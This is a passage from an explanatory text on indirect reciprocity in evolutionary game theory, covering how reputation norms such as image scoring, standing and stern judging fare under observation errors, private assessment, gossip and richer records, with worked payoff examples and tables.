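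| What goes wrong | Condition for cooperation without punishment | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees some acts | b > c | Not needed |
| People don't know some recipients' reputations | qb > c | Yes |
| Observers mistake refusal for help | (1 − δ)b > c | Yes |
| Observers assign the wrong reputation | (1 − 2μ)b > c | No |
| Intended help fails | (1 − e)b > c | No |

Punishment is useful when free-riders often go unnoticed. Murase (2024) studied this case in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*. When b = 3, c = 1 and observers notice only one refusal in four, the threat of refusal is too weak to sustain cooperation, but the threat of punishment in the example is strong enough.

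Errors that give cooperative people bad reputations are different, because donors then keep punishing people who have done nothing wrong. With an assessment error of one third, refusal alone can no longer sustain cooperation. Punishment still can, but players' average payoff over one turn in each role is −0.17, less than the 0 they would get if nobody helped or punished.

Carl gives up some of his own payoff to punish Dora, so observers can't mistake him for someone who refuses to help just to protect that payoff. But they still need to know the recipient's reputation. If they judged by the act alone, approving of both help and punishment and disapproving of refusal, donors would choose whichever approved act reduced their own payoff less, whoever the recipient was. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, donors would punish Ben as well as Dora.

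## What happens when observers disagree about who is good?

An observer who doesn't know Dora's reputation may misjudge Carl for refusing to help her. Under private assessment, an observer whose opinion of Dora differs from Carl's may also misjudge him.

### One misperception among three neighbours

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl all think well of one another. Ben lends Ana his jump leads, but Carl, watching from across the street, thinks he saw Ben turn her away. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, use a case like this to show how one mistake grows:

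1. Carl now thinks Ben is bad, while Ana and Ben know that he helped.
2. Ben asks Carl for help. Carl refuses, as a discriminator should when he meets someone bad.
3. Ana and Ben still think well of Ben, so to them Carl's refusal is selfish. They now think Carl is bad.

One false belief about Ben has led to two bad opinions of Carl, although everyone followed the rule. This happens under all of the leading eight rules, since each assigns a bad reputation to a player who refuses to help a good recipient.

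What happens next depends on the rule. Suppose Ben turns to Ana instead, she helps him, and he later helps her. Under stern judging, Carl thinks Ana has helped someone bad, so he thinks badly of her too. When Ben helps her, Carl disapproves of him for the same reason. Ana and Ben help each other and refuse Carl, Carl refuses both of them, and each side sees the other's behaviour as proof that its own judgement was right.

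Under simple standing, Carl approves of anyone who helps, whoever receives the help. He thinks well of Ben again and still thinks well of Ana. The next time one of them asks him for help, he gives it, and they think well of him again.

### What a private mistake costs a discriminator

Leimar and Hammerstein already allowed for such mistakes in 2001. If intended help fails with probability e and each observer misperceives an act with probability δ, they found that standing is stable if

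vrb < c < rb, where v = δ/(e + δ).

As before, rb is the value of a good name, and it must exceed the cost of helping. The new condition is vrb < c, where v can be read as the chance that someone Carl thinks is bad is bad only in his eyes. Everyone sees when help fails, so the donor gets a bad name with everyone, but when Carl misperceives an act, only he thinks badly of the donor. If he then refuses to help that person, the others think he has refused someone good, and he loses a good name worth rb. Refusing people he thinks are bad therefore loses him vrb on average and saves him c.

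The next table uses b = 1, c = 0.25 and a group of 100 with 500 encounters, so that r is 0.83.

| Help fails (e) | Observer misperceives (δ) | v | Expected loss from refusing (vrb) | Is standing stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.42 | No |
| 4% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.17 | Yes |

The two error rates add up to 5% in both rows, so the kind of error matters here rather than the total. Reducing both rates by the same factor doesn't help, because v depends only on their ratio and is still one half when e = δ = 0.001. More accidents would make standing more stable, because they create bad names that everybody agrees on.

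Leimar and Hammerstein found that standing usually beat image scoring even where it was not stable.

### Errors that observers don't share

Takahashi and Mashima argued that theorists reached different conclusions about standing because they modelled misperception differently. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's work, either everyone misperceives an act or no one does. This shared error only makes reputation depend less on behaviour, and Glynatsi and colleagues can account for it by adjusting the assessment rule. Takahashi and Mashima instead let each observer err independently.

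The simulations used groups of 300 players and ran for 10,000 generations, with 1,500 encounters in each generation. Every run began with all players using the same strategy, and unconditional helpers and defectors could arise by mutation. Acts went wrong 2.5% of the time, and observers misperceived acts equally often. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 1. The table shows the average share of players who still used the original strategy, over 30 runs.

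| Benefit | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 55% | 100% | 99% |
| 8 | 0% | 16% | 100% | 91% |
| 10 | 0% | 2% | 99% | 52% |

Simple standing does worse as the benefit rises. This agrees with Leimar and Hammerstein's condition, which for these settings requires a benefit below about 2.4. A higher benefit makes a good reputation worth more, so a discriminator loses more when others misjudge his refusal to help. Unconditional helpers avoid this loss, so they multiply, and defectors then exploit them. With a benefit of 10, defectors made up 97% of the population.

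Under stern judging and shunning, observers also judge anyone who helps a bad recipient to be bad, so unconditional helpers lose their good reputations too. Takahashi and Mashima concluded that when people misperceive acts independently, condemning those who help the bad, which they summed up as "the friend of my enemy is my enemy", matters more than excusing those who refuse to help the bad.

They also thought independent errors were more realistic, because stories change as they pass from person to person. They believed that even 99% agreement would have much the same effect as fully independent errors.

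### Why stern judging breaks down in the long run

Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki came to the opposite conclusion about stern judging in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. In their model, everyone uses stern judging, a fraction q of the population sees each encounter, and each observer gives the wrong verdict with probability μ. They proved that if q is even slightly below 1 or μ is even slightly above 0, players end up thinking well of exactly half of the others, at random.

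When two observers disagree about one person, they also come to disagree about anyone they see choosing whether to help that person. Suppose they disagree about Dora and watch Carl's encounter with her. If Carl helps her, the observer who thinks well of her approves and the other disapproves. If he refuses, their verdicts are reversed.

If everyone sees every act, we can work out how fast disagreement grows. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen person. Two observers who agree about the recipient still reach different verdicts if exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability k = 2μ(1 − μ). After everyone has been a donor once more,

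next d = d(1 − k) + (1 − d)k.

With μ = 0.05, two observers disagree about 10% of people after one turn, 33% after five turns and 44% after ten, and this share settles at one half. Discriminators then help at random. If b = 3 and c = 1, they earn 1 over two turns. Half of the population also considers a defector among them good, so he earns 1.5 and defectors invade.

Missing a few acts is enough to start this process. Kim and Murase found that missed acts are harmless, but only when everybody misses the same ones. In a sample simulation by Uchida and Sasaki, 100 players each saw 99% of encounters and misjudged 1% of those they saw. All the players began with good reputations, but after 5,000 encounters, or about 50 turns as donor each, their opinions of one another had become disordered.

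Takahashi and Mashima's players lived much shorter lives, acting as donors only about five times before a new generation started, again with everyone in good standing. By the reasoning above, stern judges at the simulation's error rates should help in about 88% of encounters over five turns, and in the simulation they helped in 87% to 88%. Over fifty turns, the predicted rate falls to about 60%. Stern judging probably did well in that simulation because each generation ended before disagreement had spread far. In a second test, Takahashi and Mashima ran a population of 1,000 with 1% invaders for 50 rounds, and stern judging again resisted them. That result is harder to reconcile with Uchida and Sasaki's proof, at least at the higher error rates.

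### The leading eight with private opinions

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested all eight norms in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their model, each bystander has a 90% chance of learning of an act, and anyone who learns of it has a 5% chance of misperceiving it.

The study first kept strategies fixed in groups of 90, with 30 followers of one norm, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 defectors. The next table shows the average share of each type that the followers considered good during the second half of two million encounters. The figures come from Schmid (2021), *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, a thesis that includes the study.

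| Norm | Fellow followers | Unconditional helpers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 88% | 97% | 8% |
| L2, consistent standing | 57% | 63% | 10% |
| L3, simple standing | 90% | 96% | 31% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% |
| L6, stern judging | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| L7, staying | 86% | 95% | 5% |
| L8, judging | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under L1 to L5 and L7, followers think better of unconditional helpers than of one another. This is a milder form of image scoring's weakness, in which discriminators lose their good reputations by refusing to help some people. Under L6, followers can't tell anyone apart, and under L8 they come to think badly of everyone.

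Hilbe and colleagues also calculated what happens after a single disagreement. Everyone follows the same norm, and at first everyone thinks well of everyone else, except that one player thinks badly of one other. Nobody makes any further mistakes. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the population always returns to full agreement. Under the other four norms, it can split permanently into two camps, like Ana and Ben against Carl.

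The norms also differ in how quickly they recover. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), the main reason is how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. If observers approve, as under L1, L3, L4 and L7, they can still agree about the donor when they disagree about the recipient.

In a third test, each run included one of the eight norms, unconditional help and defection, and players could switch strategies by copying those who earned more. With 50 players, b = 5 and c = 1, defectors predominated in the runs with L3, L4, L5 and L6. L8 coexisted with defectors, but nobody helped. L1 and L7 were moderately common, and only L2 became the usual strategy. Even with these three norms, players typically helped in less than 70% of encounters.

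L2 came out ahead even though its followers considered only 57% of one another good. They disapprove when a good donor helps a bad recipient, so unconditional helpers also often lose their good reputations. This creates a dilemma for every norm. If observers approve of helping bad recipients, disagreements get resolved, but unconditional helpers keep better reputations than discriminators. Disapproval keeps unconditional helpers in check but makes disagreements last longer.

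*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) allows a wider choice of assessment rules. In its model, cooperation under private assessment is stable only if observers approve of helping the bad, because cooperators otherwise lose their good reputations.

L2 wasn't stable against every alternative either. With benefits between about 1.5 and 5, mutants could invade if they followed L2 except that they thought badly of good donors who refused to help bad recipients, a justified defection that L2 excuses.

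### Can simple standing survive?

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki were more optimistic about simple standing. They studied a large population in which everyone sees every act and each observer independently misjudges it with probability μ. All players cooperate with those they consider good and defect against those they consider bad, but they can use any of the 16 second-order assessment rules. Mutants therefore judge differently from residents, whereas most earlier analyses considered only mutants who act differently.

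Three rules can be evolutionarily stable: simple standing, shunning and calling everybody bad. Of these, only simple standing leads to much cooperation. Stern judging is never stable, no matter how small the error rate or how large the benefit.

Disagreement stays small under simple standing. If μ is 2%, the population looks roughly like this:

| Share of players | What they last did as donor | Share of others who think them good |
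|---|---|---|
| 96% | Helped | 98% |
| 2% | Refused someone whom only they thought bad | 4% |
| 2% | Refused someone whom nearly everyone thought bad | 94% |

Players still help in about 96% of encounters.

Simple standing is stable only if the benefit lies between a lower and an upper limit. For example, it is stable when μ = 0.1 and the benefit is three times the cost. Above the upper limit, mutants who approve of everybody invade.

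Murase and Hilbe, in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), arrive at a much lower upper limit. They find that when errors are rare, simple standing is stable only if b is between c and 2c. The difference seems to lie in the mutants. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's mutants mean to approve of everybody but still make mistakes, so they think badly of a few people and refuse them. Murase and Hilbe also allow true ALLC players, who ignore reputations altogether. With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 2%, the payoffs are approximately:

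| Player | Recipients he helps | Others who think him good | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 96% | 96% | 1.92 |
| Mutant who means to approve of everybody | 98% | 96% | 1.90 |
| ALLC | 100% | 98% | 1.94 |

The limit of 2c also follows from the recognition threshold. A donor considers about 4% of people bad. Observers consider half of those people good, so they recognise only half of the refusals he considers justified. The fraction they recognise must exceed 1 − c/b, which is less than a half only if b is below 2c.

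Leimar and Hammerstein's formula is stricter. Without execution errors, it gives v = 1 instead of one half, so standing could never be stable. The formula seems to leave out people whom everyone considers bad because they refused someone they had misperceived. Including them gives v = δ/(e + 2δ), which doesn't change the conclusion in either example above.

The limit may also explain why simple standing failed in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, where the benefit was five times the cost. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki themselves point to a difference in method. They asked whether a rare mutant earns more in a very large population, while Hilbe and colleagues simulated small populations, where chance also matters.

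If ALLC does invade, it may not take over, because a good reputation again loses value as discriminators become rarer. With b = 3, c = 1 and rare errors, ALLC should stop spreading when discriminators fall to about half of the population, and only a third are needed to keep defectors out. These two shares are closer together when the benefit is larger. With b = 10, they are 11% and 10%, so a small change in the population could let defectors in. Murase and Hilbe note that earlier studies found stable mixtures of simple standing and ALLC, but it is unknown whether these mixtures can resist a wider range of mutants.

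### How much agreement is enough?

Murase and Hilbe show that a norm's stability depends on how correlated observers' opinions are. If Carl thinks well of Ben and badly of Dora, stability depends on how likely another observer is to agree with him in each case. The table gives the conditions that follow from their formulas for b = 3, c = 1 and very rare errors, along with the agreement that arises when everyone watches every act.

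| | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed about people a donor thinks good | more than 33% | more than 67% |
| Actual agreement about them | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Agreement needed about people a donor thinks bad | more than 67% | more than 33% |
| Actual agreement about them | 50% | 50% |

Both norms fail, but for different reasons. Under simple standing, Carl has good reason to help Ben, but he also does better by helping Dora, because half of the observers would blame him for refusing her. Under stern judging, he has too little reason to help Ben.

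Opinions are least correlated if only one person sees each encounter. Carl then can't infer from his own opinion of Dora what the observer thinks of her, so he can't expect refusing her to look any better than refusing Ben. His payoff depends only on how often he helps, just as under image scoring, even though observers take the recipient's reputation into account. He therefore has no incentive to act on his opinion of the recipient, and Murase and Hilbe prove that in this case no second-order norm can make conditional cooperation strictly stable.

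### Gossip

Gossip is one remedy for disagreement. Murase and Hilbe apply their theory to an earlier model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, in which only one observer, on average, sees each act, and players then gossip. In each conversation, a player replaces his opinion of someone with another player's. Gossip of duration τ reduces disagreement to exp(−τ) times what it would be among independent observers.

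With b = 3, c = 1 and an assessment error of 2%, the stability conditions imply that stern judging becomes stable once τ exceeds about 0.2. At that threshold, gossip removes only about 18% of the disagreement, but players help in just 60% of encounters. They help in 94% when τ = 1.

Keeping opinions aligned takes many conversations in a large group, because each conversation changes only one opinion. At a τ of 0.2, players must replace each opinion about ten times in a group of 100, and about a hundred times in a group of 1,000, before they next observe one another. Murase and Hilbe suggest that this difficulty may limit how large a cooperative group can grow.

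Gossip in this model brings opinions into agreement without making them more accurate. Carl may learn from Ana that Ben did help her, or he may just as easily persuade her friends that Ben refused. Either outcome restores Carl's incentive, because he only needs others to share his view.

The model also assumes that people pass on their real opinions. Murase and Hilbe add that gossip may be costly, and that they considered only mutants who act differently. A mutant whose rule for judging others produces more agreement might still invade.

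### Scores that absorb a single mistake

Another remedy is to score players on a scale instead of labelling them only "good" or "bad". Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) adapt the leading eight in this way in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Each observer keeps a private score for every player, raising it after an act he approves of and lowering it after one he disapproves of. He treats a player as good if the score reaches a threshold.

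Suppose 5 is the highest score and 4 is enough to count as good. Ben always behaves well, and Carl misjudges 5% of his acts. If Carl could only rate Ben as good or bad, he would think badly of Ben 5% of the time. With scores, one mistake takes Ben from 5 to 4, and Carl still helps him. Carl refuses only once Ben's score falls to 3, and it is that low only about 0.3% of the time. Most misperceptions therefore never lead to a refusal that others could misjudge.

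Scores make four of the eight norms more likely to evolve, with high rates of cooperation even when observers often make mistakes. Schmid's thesis concludes that a successful norm must not be "gullible", meaning that bad players must not gain a good reputation too easily. This probably rules out L3 to L6, under which defectors improve their reputations by refusing to help one another.

The margin that protects Ben from Carl's mistakes could also protect someone who refuses on purpose. Leimar and Hammerstein's h = 1 player exploited image scoring this way, refusing whenever he had a point to spare. A wider margin prevents more false accusations but also lets players get away with more selfish refusals.

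### Generosity and empathy

In direct reciprocity, a little generosity solves a similar problem. Two Tit For Tat players can end a cycle of retaliation that began by accident if one of them occasionally helps after a refusal. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) tests whether generosity also works for the leading eight.

Players can be generous by sometimes thinking well of someone the rule condemns, or by sometimes helping someone they think is bad. Forgiving opinions made cooperation worse under all eight norms. Observers forgive independently, so when Carl forgives Dora and Ana doesn't, Carl and Ana have a new disagreement. Generous acts did less harm because everyone can see them. They sometimes raised cooperation slightly, but the norms still failed to evolve.

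Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also list empathy among the mechanisms that other researchers have found to help. An empathetic observer judges Carl by Carl's opinion of Ben rather than the observer's own. Ana would then excuse Carl for refusing Ben, since Carl believed that Ben had turned her away. But she would have to know what Carl believed, and a selfish donor has reason to claim that he thought badly of the person he refused.

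## When can cooperation last although observers see only the act?

With b = 3, c = 1 and an assessment error of 5%, a discriminator under image scoring gives up 1.7 whenever he refuses someone like Dora. Yet cooperation survives in several models where observers see only the act. Each model drops an assumption used to prove that only ALLD is strictly stable under first-order assessment.

### Forgiving enough refusals

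One way out is to give up strict preference. Suppose observers always approve of help and forgive each refusal with probability f, whoever the recipient was. Among discriminators a good name is worth b, so helping adds (1 − f)b to a donor's expected future payoff. This equals the cost of helping when

f = 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, observers must forgive two refusals in three. Carl then neither gains nor loses by refusing Dora, and the same is true of Ana and Ben, so every action rule earns the same. If nobody makes mistakes, an ALLC player always gets 3 and gives up 1, while an ALLD player gives up nothing and gets 3 two thirds of the time, so both earn 2 on average. Discriminating is an equilibrium because no player can gain by switching alone, but nobody has a reason to prefer it.

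Forgiveness also stops bad reputations from spreading. With an assessment error of 5%, donors are indifferent between helping and refusing when observers mean to forgive 63% of refusals. About 92.5% of discriminators then have a good reputation, compared with 50% under image scoring.

The trouble starts when a few players stop discriminating. If only a share x of the population responds to reputation, helping pays when x is greater than

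c/[(1 − f)b].

Without forgiveness this threshold is 33%. It is 67% if observers forgive half of all refusals, and 100% if they forgive two thirds. A population of discriminators at the point of indifference therefore has no safety margin. If 10% of the players are defectors and nobody makes mistakes, defectors earn 1.80 and discriminators 1.70, and the gap widens as defectors spread. Unconditional helpers who drift in lower x in the same way. The population is not neutrally stable, since even a small group of defectors does better than the residents.

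*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this strategy, "generous scoring", to Generous Tit For Tat, which sometimes helps a partner who has just refused to help. It describes generous scoring as stable, but only in the sense that a single player gains nothing by switching to another strategy.

Strategies of this kind can nevertheless evolve. In simulations with 50 players and a benefit five times the cost, players could adopt any probabilities of trusting someone who had helped and someone who had refused. Populations tended to settle either near ALLD or near strategies that always reward help and forgive some refusals. Cooperation was common when new strategies appeared rarely, but declined quickly once more than about one appeared per generation.

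Forgiving opinions made cooperation worse under the leading eight with private assessment. They don't cause the same problem when observers are first-order, because these observers ignore the recipient's reputation. If Carl forgives Dora and Ana doesn't, their disagreement about Dora doesn't affect how they judge anyone who later helps or refuses her.

### When a good name matters less with age

In Brandt and Sigmund's three-way tie, ALLC, discriminators and ALLD all earn the same. The tie depends on each refusal lowering a player's payoff by the same amount on average. It can break if all players start at the same time and have fewer rounds left after each one.

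Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation and plays exactly four rounds, acting once as donor and once as recipient in each. Attempts to help fail 5% of the time, b = 3 and c = 1. Selection then leads to a mixture of 61% discriminators and 39% unconditional helpers. The total payoffs in this mixture are as follows.

| Player | Payoff over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Discriminator | 7.34 |
| ALLC | 7.34 |
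| Rare ALLD | 6.17 |
| Rare player who helps everyone in the first three rounds and nobody in the last | 8.29 |

Defectors now earn clearly less than the residents. Bad reputations accumulate over the rounds, so discriminators refuse to help mostly late in life, when they have little or no future help to lose. A defector refuses from the first round, when a good reputation is most valuable. The share of discriminators could fall from 61% to about 47% before defectors began to spread.

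The mixture is stable only against ALLD and against changes in its own proportions. As the last row shows, it is not stable if players can count rounds, because their best plan is then to stop helping at the end, whatever the recipient's reputation. Once everyone does so, a good reputation brings no help in the last round, so players have no reason to help in the third round, and cooperation unravels from the end.

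In *The Logic of Reprobation*, Brandt and Sigmund (2004) found that how scoring compares with standing can depend on how the number of interactions per player is distributed. In their simulations, each player kept a personal list of everyone's image. Standing did better than scoring by most measures, but scoring could also sustain cooperation when players made errors.

Later authors describe the favourable distribution differently. Berger and Grüne mention a fixed or Poisson-distributed number of rounds that everyone plays in step, while Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2012), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, mention a binomially distributed number. In all three cases, the current round is more likely to be the last the longer people have played, which is the property that matters in the four-round example. If another round always follows with the same probability, a good reputation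 keeps its value and the tie returns.

Brandt and Sigmund's 2005 paper on moral hazard drops another assumption, that donors are equally well informed throughout life. If people's social networks grow with age, making them more likely to know a recipient's record, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can resist defectors.

Tanabe and colleagues list further exceptions, which they consider quite restricted. For example, cooperation can survive under image scoring if defectors sometimes help or if reputations are almost invisible. Berger and Grüne add models in which people interact in groups of three or more.

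### Looking at more than one past act

If observers remember only a donor's last act, a single refusal makes him look just like a defector. In 2011, Ulrich Berger proposed a rule called tolerant scoring, in which a discriminator looks at two of the recipient's past acts and refuses to help only if both were refusals. Berger compared this strategy only with ALLC and ALLD. Berger and Grüne then extended the analysis to any number of observed acts and any level of tolerance.

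In the model, a donor sees a random sample of n of the recipient's past acts and helps if it contains at most i refusals. The extreme cases are ALLC, which helps whatever the sample shows, and ALLD, which never helps. Newcomers get the benefit of the doubt, and intended help sometimes fails.

Suppose donors look at three acts and forgive one refusal, and that help fails 5% of the time. If a player has helped in a share p of his past encounters, the chance that he gets help is

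0.95 × (3p² − 2p³).

When everyone follows this rule, the rate of helping settles at about 94%. The next table gives the average payoffs over one turn in each role, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Player | How often he helps | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Forgives one refusal in three acts (resident) | 94% | 1.880 |
| Forgives two | 95% | 1.879 |
| ALLC | 95% | 1.879 |
| Forgives none | 79% | 1.735 |
| ALLD | 0% | 0 |

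The resident rule earns the most, so it is evolutionarily stable against the others. With these error rates, it stays stable when the benefit is between about 1.5 and 3.4 times the cost.

Tolerance works because each refusal harms a player more when he has many of them. A donor who sees one refusal in a sample of his acts still helps him, but a donor who sees two does not. When few people have bad records, a discriminator seldom has to refuse, and most observers overlook it when he does, whereas a defector refuses every time. Observers who know nothing about Dora can still tell Carl from a defector, provided that people like Dora are rare.

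Berger and Grüne prove that when donors look at two or more acts, a rule is evolutionarily stable for some range of costs and benefits if it forgives at least one refusal, but not all of them, and can sustain cooperation when everyone follows it. Between these ranges, a mixture of two neighbouring levels of tolerance can be stable. Very tolerant rules can be stable even in what they interpret as poor societies, where people who want to help often lack the means. For example, a rule under which donors look at five acts and refuse only if all five were refusals can be stable even when almost 80% of attempts to help fail.

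The payoff differences in the table are small. ALLC earns only 0.001 less than the residents, so chance could easily outweigh selection in a small population. Berger and Grüne also leave open how many discriminators are needed for cooperation to start.

Their proof covers only mutants who use a different threshold. In the model, as under image scoring, a mutant's payoff depends on how often he helps, not on whom he helps. A mutant who ignores records and helps a random 94% of recipients therefore earns as much as a discriminator. If he helps 93.8%, he earns about 0.00005 more. Even this tiny advantage means that discriminators are not evolutionarily stable if the possible mutants include random helpers.

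### Three reputations

Tanabe and colleagues reached a similar result by adding a third reputation between good and bad. Helping moves a donor up one level unless he is already at the top, and refusing moves him down one unless he is already at the bottom. A generous discriminator helps people at the top and middle levels and refuses those at the bottom.

If Carl has a top reputation and refuses to help Dora, he falls only to the middle, where generous discriminators still help him. His next recipient probably has a good reputation, so Carl helps and returns to the top. A defector keeps refusing and falls to the bottom.

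Tanabe and colleagues tested all eight rules by which a donor can respond to the recipient's reputation, with a 2% chance that help fails and a 2% chance that an assessment is wrong.

| Benefit divided by cost | Stable population under image scoring |
|---|---|
| 1.9 to 8.2 | Generous discriminators, mixed with players who refuse only people at the middle level |
| 8.2 to 12.5 | Generous discriminators alone |
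| Above 12.5 | Generous discriminators mixed with ALLC |

Donors help in more than 94% of encounters in all three cases. The second type in the first row helps people at the bottom but not those in the middle. Hardly anyone is at the bottom, so its members behave almost like strict discriminators, who help only people at the top.

As errors become rarer, only the mixture in the first row survives, and the share of generous discriminators in it approaches 1 − c/b. This share equals the forgiveness probability that makes donors indifferent when every player forgives at random. A donor at the top who refuses someone saves c and falls to the middle, where he can expect one turn as recipient before he recovers. If a share 1 − c/b of the population overlooks his lower reputation, he loses (c/b) × b = c on average on that turn, which cancels what he saved. With b = 3 and c = 1, two thirds of the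 players forgive him every time.

None of the eight rules takes the donor's own reputation into account, which excludes an important mutant. Leimar and Hammerstein's h = 1 player would refuse when his own reputation was at the top and help when it was lower. When b = 10 and c = 1, generous discriminators are stable on their own. With the same 2% error rates, they earn 8.80 over one turn in each role, but a rare h = 1 player earns 9.10 and would therefore invade.

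### Why a longer record is not enough

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that cooperation can't be strictly stable in the donation game even with a richer record. This holds even if observers keep a complete list of each player's past actions and donors can consult their own list as well as the recipient's.

They study pairs who choose at the same time whether to help each other. Two quantities describe the temptation to refuse. G is what you gain by refusing a partner who helps, and L is what you lose by helping a partner who refuses. Both are multiples of what each player earns when both help. In the donation game helping always costs c, so

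G = L = c/(b − c),

which is 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. The theorem covers every game in which L is no greater than G, and every way of keeping records of a player's own acts.

Suppose two players with identical records meet in a strict equilibrium. Because they are in the same position, either both help or both refuse. If both help, each must strictly prefer to help a partner who helps. Each must also prefer to help a partner who refuses, because the effect on their own record is the same and refusing is no more tempting than it is against a partner who helps. Players with this record therefore help everyone. By the same reasoning, if both refuse, players with this record refuse everyone.

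People then decide whether to help based only on their own record, not their partner's. A better record brings no extra help, so nobody has a reason to maintain one, and everybody refuses to help. Always defecting (ALLD) is the only strict equilibrium.

This is why first-order models of the donation game always leave some tie or some untested mutant. The theorem lets a player deviate to any strategy, whereas Berger and Grüne allow only other thresholds, and Tanabe and colleagues allow only eight rules. If L is smaller than G, so that refusing is more tempting against a helper than against someone who refuses, cooperation fails even in equilibria with ties, as long as players don't randomise.

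### When refusing is more tempting against a refuser

The proof breaks down when L is greater than G, as in the example of mobbing a predator. Economists call this strategic complementarity.

In their earlier paper, Clark and colleagues show how a very simple record can then sustain cooperation. A player's record is the number of times observers have recorded him as refusing. Newborns start at 0. Each refusal adds 1, and because of noise an act of help occasionally adds 1 too. Nothing lowers the number. Two players help each other only if both records are below a fixed limit K. Someone who reaches K refuses everyone for the rest of his life, and everyone refuses him.

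Observers never excuse a refusal. When Carl, whose record is still good, meets Dora, whose record has reached the limit, he refuses her, and his count rises just as it would if he had refused Ben. Good records don't disappear, because players die and are replaced by newborns, who start with good records.

Let s be the share of players with good records, and suppose lives are long and noise is rare. The equilibrium must meet two conditions.

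Take first a player who is one refusal away from the limit and meets Dora. She will refuse him, and he must be willing to refuse her although this ruins his record for good. If he kept his record, he could expect about 1/(1 − s) more encounters before he next had to refuse someone, and would earn s in each on average. His record is therefore worth s/(1 − s). Saving it by helping Dora would cost him L, so he refuses her only if s/(1 − s) is less than L, or

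s < L/(1 + L).

A newborn is the player most tempted to cheat a partner with a good record, because he has all his permitted refusals left. An extra refusal hurts him only if he lives long enough to reach the limit, and the chance of that is 1 − s. It then costs him s/(1 − s), so the expected loss is s. He helps only if

s > G.

Both conditions can hold only if G is less than L/(1 + L). Refusing must therefore be considerably more tempting against a refuser than against a cooperator.

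| | Donation game with b = 3, c = 1 | Same game, but helping a refuser costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Good records must exceed | 50% | 50% |
| Good records must stay below | 33% | 60% |
| Can the equilibrium exist? | No | Yes |

Cooperation cannot last in the donation game for any b and c, because the share would have to be above c/(b − c) and below c/b, which is smaller. In the second game cooperation is possible, but at most 60% of players have good records. Help occurs only when two of them meet, so players help each other in at most 36% of encounters.

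Each player strictly prefers to follow the rule at every record, and no other strategy does better. Clark and colleagues also tested groups of mutants with a different limit. In one simulation, 95% of players had a limit of five and 5% had a limit of one. The mutants did well at first by refusing to cooperate with helpers, but soon built up bad records and died out. As lives become longer and noise rarer, the limit must be adjusted to suit both, because with any fixed limit nearly everyone who lives long enough ends up with a bad record.

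More complicated strategies do much better. In the 2021 paper, Clark and colleagues show that almost everyone can help almost all the time if G is below 1 and L is greater than G, again with long lives and little noise. One method is to judge a partner only by encounters a fixed number of periods apart. An error then affects only some later encounters, and its consequences end sooner.

If G is 1 or more, L must exceed G + G². Some players must then help even partners who are about to refuse them, so people acquire bad records more slowly. These results assume that two partners never refuse each other when both could do better by helping and neither would want to switch to refusing.

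With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is impossible if helping a refuser lowers the helper's payoff by exactly 1, but becomes possible if the loss is even slightly larger. Whether the impossibility result applies to a real form of help therefore depends on the size of this loss, which most models fix by assumption.

Clark and colleagues describe two earlier results that also use complementarity. Takahashi found strict cooperative equilibria in which players see all of a partner's past acts, but his model has no noise or newcomers, and players need a shared calendar. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin found in 2018 that a small share of committed defectors can make cooperation stable, though not necessarily strict, when patient players see a few of a partner's past acts. A refusal among those acts then suggests that the partner may refuse again, and complementarity makes it worthwhile to refuse him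 first.

This requires each partner to choose before fully seeing what the other does. A player who could act before his partner could respond would escape the consequences of his record, and cooperation would collapse in a strict equilibrium. Complementarity also can't help Carl if Dora only asks for jump leads and has no decision to make.

### Walking away

Refusing to help is hard to judge because it can be either a punishment or a way to cheat. Clark and colleagues show that records of acts are enough to sustain cooperation if people have a punishment that nobody would use for selfish reasons.

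Suppose either partner can walk away. Two players get 2 each if they help each other and 0.5 each if one walks away, while a player who refuses a helper gets 3. Observers can ignore walking away and record only refusals. Players help partners with a clean record and walk away from everyone else. Carl can therefore avoid Dora without damaging his reputation. Ana could walk away from Ben too, but she would get 0.5 instead of 2. She is still tempted to refuse him, which would give her 3, but observers can recognise that as cheating without knowing anything about Ben.

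The equilibrium is strict if a player whose partner leaves does slightly worse by staying than by leaving too. If he does equally well either way, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but not a strict one.

Clark and colleagues relate this to a debate about human cooperation. Some researchers argue that people must care about more than their own payoff to enforce cooperation, partly because others may mistake a deserved punishment for a selfish act. Others think that people mostly just avoid those who cheat. The model supports the second view when people can leave a partner but lose something by doing so. If Carl gains by avoiding Dora because he no longer has to help her, as in the donation game, observers again can't tell whether his defection is justified or selfish.

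## Is the difference between selfish and justified defection the whole explanation?

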